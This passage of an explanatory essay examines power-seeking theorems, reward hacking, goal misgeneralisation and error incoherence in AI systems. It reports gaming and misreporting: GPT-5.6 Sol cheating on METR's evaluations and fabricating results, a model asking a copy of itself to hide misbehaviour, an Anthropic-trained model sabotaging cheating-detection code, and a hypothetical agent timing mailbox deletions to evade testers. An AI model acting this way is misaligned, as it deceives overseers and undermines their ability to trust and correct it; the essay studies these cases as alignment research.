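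Turner later came to agree with much of Ngo's view. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the theorems, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. He has also written that Ngo was right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that ignoring Ngo had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that plans using an internal utility function, but not about the policy optimal for its training reward.

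An appendix to the original paper already illustrated part of the difficulty with an agent that can go left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, three outcomes are possible, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. By the textbook definition, going right gives the agent more power. But the agent will never find those two actions by trial and error, so in practice it can reach only one outcome on the right, compared with two on the left. The two actions are like the administrator key, which an optimal policy includes although no agent can find it.

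Turner and colleagues therefore define a second kind of power, relative to the best policy that the agent knows how to find. At the starting point, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the five outcomes has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. This version can describe real agents, but an observer has to know what the agent can do before applying it.

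### Replacing optimality with flexibility

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, went further and dropped optimality from the theorems. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure produces an outcome in the set A when its settings are θ. The settings could be a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement φ of the settings always reverses a preference for A:

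if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ)

If so, at least as many rearrangements of any θ favour B as favour A. If n different rearrangements reverse the preference, and they never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

An agent that maximises reward satisfies this condition when B contains more outcomes than A, and so does a simple learner that tries various actions and then sticks with the one that seemed best. A procedure does not satisfy it if it always chooses an outcome in A, whatever its settings.

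Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the role of skill with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a treasure-collecting adventure game that is very hard for learning algorithms. DQN, an early method for training neural networks by reinforcement learning, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so the agent stays there however developers change the rewards for items elsewhere. With an algorithm that can explore a few more rooms, developers can get the agent to leave the first room by swapping the reward for a key inside it with the reward for a sword outside.

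Training only has to be flexible enough that a different reward would produce an agent that behaves differently. It doesn't have to come near the optimal policy for its reward, so greater skill matters here for a different reason than in Hubinger's argument. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more flexible in this way and will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world under most rewards.

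This theorem avoids the objection that trained agents aren't optimal, but it uses "seek" in a very weak sense. A procedure that chooses its final outcome at random also tends to seek power in this sense, because most outcomes are in the larger set. The theorem is about how many settings lead to an outcome in that set, and it applies even to systems that have no aims.

It also still counts reward functions that nobody would choose. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) by considering only goals that fit the rewards the agent received in training. If the helpdesk agent never faced a choice about shutdown in training, many goals fit those rewards but disagree about shutdown. A goal that favours shutdown can be changed into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward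 for some state that the agent can keep returning to. The agent can then collect the larger reward repeatedly, and the training rewards stay the same. Most goals that fit the training rewards therefore favour avoiding shutdown if the agent cares enough about the future.

This is a better argument for worrying about trained agents, since developers can't train on every situation. But it holds only if the agent learns a goal and pursues it competently, and if training doesn't favour goals that lead the agent to accept shutdown. Whether neural networks meet those conditions is an empirical question.

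The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For a catastrophe, agents would have to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. If we include an agent's scruples in its reward function, Thorstad's point is that the agents people build may be exceptions to a claim about "most" reward functions, and counting all possible reward functions can't rule that out.

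*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but notes that many choices can't be ranked by how much power they bring, so the claim often predicts nothing. The claim is more useful for prediction when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

Researchers can reject optimal policies and still take the danger seriously. Ngo, for example, co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which predicts that very capable systems will learn harmful goals and seek power, without assuming that they are optimal. Such a system would be deceptively aligned, and rewarding its good behaviour would reinforce the harmful goal behind it. During training, it would appear to approach the optimal policy for its base objective while pursuing a different objective.

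### Better agents and worse results

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested how an agent's capability affects its pursuit of a flawed reward. They trained agents on proxy rewards in several simulated environments, varying factors such as network size and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

Some of the changes were sudden. In a traffic simulation like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, agents with small networks let their car merge onto the motorway, but agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp to keep the average speed high. Nobody could have predicted the switch by extrapolating from the smaller agents, but someone might have by asking which policy was best for average speed.

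This is clear evidence of convergence towards the optimal policy for the base objective, which in this experiment was the proxy. However, the environments were small, and stopping a car is an easy action to discover. The result supports checking the optimal policy for exploits that an agent could plausibly find, but it doesn't suggest that any agent will find a random 128-bit key.

By 2026 similar behaviour was interfering with attempts to measure the most capable AI systems available. In June the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR considers it cheating to try to score better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. Sol sometimes tried to uncover hidden information about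 the tests or the expected answers, and METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
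| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally uses the first method, but it doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The 11.3-hour estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts at the same tasks. Sol therefore looks far more capable when judged by whether it got a passing score than by whether it did the work as instructed.

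We would expect this kind of cheating from a system that had moved towards the best policy for passing automatic tests. If OpenAI used such tests as rewards, Sol may have been pursuing its base objective. But METR's evaluation didn't train Sol or give it any reward, so the behaviour must come from something it had already learned. Sol might have learned to care about passing tests, or only to look for shortcuts in coding tasks, and it would be hard to tell which from this evaluation. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so comparing Sol with other models doesn't isolate the effect of capability on cheating.

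OpenAI has itself reported similar behaviour. In its system card, as quoted by R&D World, the company acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that such misbehaviour was easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse tendencies too. It would be more worried by a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If developers penalise only the cheating they notice, the optimal policy is to cheat where they won't notice, so a fall in detected cheating could mean that training is bringing the model closer to that policy.

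### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they let a model learn to cheat at programming tasks. They first trained it on documents that described ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they could be cheated in those ways.

The model learned to cheat, which its training rewarded. At about the same point, it began to do much worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

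The model pursued the base objective by cheating, but nothing in the programming reward favoured the sabotage, so the optimal policy for that reward gives no reason to expect it. The model seems to have learned something broader from being rewarded for cheating, perhaps a picture of itself as the kind of system that breaks rules.

In a further experiment that supports this reading, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. Cheating earned the same reward with or without this permission, so a test based on the optimal policy for that reward would have given the same result in both cases. The difference came from how the model interpreted its cheating. This fits Turner's account of reward as shaping an agent's motives better than it fits any account based on the optimal policy.

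The experiment was set up to make cheating likely, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But it shows that looking for bad optimal policies can find the original problem and miss its worst consequences.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Some agents stop following the optimal policy for their base objective without losing any skill. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 and called it goal misgeneralisation. In one game, they trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided every obstacle on its way to the end, but often ignored the coin.

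Another agent learned to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce. Thorstad recounts that when keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them and neglected the chests. In a similar experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful. It kept doing so in new surroundings until it had destroyed the forest.

All three agents behaved as if they were pursuing an objective other than the one they were trained on. The optimal policy for the coin reward would have gone to the coin wherever it was, so it matched the agent's behaviour only during training. As with the maze agent and its red doors, more training in the same levels couldn't fix this. Training in more varied levels could fix it, and moving the coin in some of the training levels made the agent less likely to miss it.

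These results don't contradict Hubinger's diagram. The agents had capability robustness without objective robustness, which the diagram treats as a separate kind of failure. But the results do count against using the optimal policy for a training objective to predict what a system will do in new situations, because the agents competently did the wrong thing even though the optimal policy for that objective was good.

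Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about more advanced systems from such examples. They involve very simple agents, and he expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems get more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he considers far from the best, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, and it answered that this would defeat the purpose of the game. He also asked what it would do as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research.

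A large language model clearly understands people's intentions better than a small game-playing agent does, but these answers are only evidence of what GPT-4o knows and is inclined to tell people. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to uncover a test's hidden answers even though it could presumably explain why doing so defeats the purpose of the test. Broader training probably makes mistakes like confusing a coin with the end of a level less common, but it won't help in the same way if the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour.

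### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system might also fail without pursuing any objective. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent from one attempt to the next. They ask the same model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer. Variance is how much its individual attempts scatter around that average. The researchers then calculate

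error-incoherence = variance / error

with both quantities added up over a set of questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, as it would if it consistently pursued a wrong goal. A value of 1 means that its mistakes are pure scatter.

Suppose a programming task has one test, which the model's code passes with probability p. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is therefore p. It is 0.9 for a model that fails one attempt in ten and 0 for a model that always fails.

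Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models on questions about science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times. In all four areas, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. However, giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is unsure, and this uncertainty could be why its answers vary.

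Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The task was simple, but it is the most direct test of whether a trained network becomes a reliable optimiser. As the networks grew, their consistent error fell faster than their variance, so variance came to make up most of the error that remained.

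Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the ratio is a poor guide to danger. A rock is perfectly coherent by this measure, and so is a broken model that always gives the same answer. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would be extremely incoherent, but RobertM didn't see why that should reassure anyone about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's colleagues, answered that this would be a much better position to be in. He expects measured trends in the types of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

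Sohl-Dickstein is right that a model with so little bias hardly ever makes a consistent mistake on the questions tested. RobertM's other complaint, that the paper assumes away deceptive systems, is harder to answer. Suppose a helpdesk agent deletes a mailbox in one conversation in a thousand, choosing the occasion at random so that testers are unlikely to catch it. Every deletion serves the same purpose, yet the agent's error-incoherence is 0.999 by the calculation above, so variation in what an agent does doesn't always mean it lacks direction.

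*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* sets aside the definition and argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from working on a long project, where an agent can notice and correct its own errors. Those corrections would make the final outcome vary less, even if the individual steps remained erratic.

The results also fit convergence towards an optimum better than the paper's title suggests. Larger models came closer to the best possible score, and on hard questions much of their remaining error was scatter. Hubinger would call most of that scatter incompetence, which his definition deliberately leaves out. But reaching the best possible score in these experiments would be harmless, because the target was the correct answer or the answer that people wanted. If a model exploited a flawed reward, researchers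 could tell that it was consistently wrong only if they had a correct answer to compare it with. METR had difficulty with Sol because a passing score no longer provided one. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their findings make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.
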